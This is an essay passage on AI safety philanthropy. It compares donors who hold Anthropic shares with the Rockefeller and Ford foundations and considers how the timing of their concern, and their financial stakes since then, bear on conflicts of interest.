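Rockefeller and Ford made their fortunes long before they set up foundations, and Rockefeller's foundation began to study labour relations only after a massacre at his own company. The main AI safety donors, by contrast, were concerned about AI before they held shares in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy began making AI grants in 2015, and Jaan Tallinn was worried about AI even earlier, but Anthropic didn't exist until 2021. Their shares therefore can't explain why they first thought AI was dangerous. This timing is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole field is a marketing campaign for Anthropic.

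The order of events is less helpful in judging what they have done since 2021, because owning the shares may have made it harder for them to change their minds. The Rockefeller Family Fund had an easier choice in one respect, because it had come to think its investment was doing harm. Many AI safety donors think Anthropic is better than its rivals, so selling would feel like abandoning an ally.

The newer donors are more like Rockefeller. Anthropic's employees are getting rich from the company first and will choose their charities afterwards, even if many of them joined because they were worried about AI. Some of them will fund research on whether their employer is dangerous, and will still own shares in it when that research is finished.
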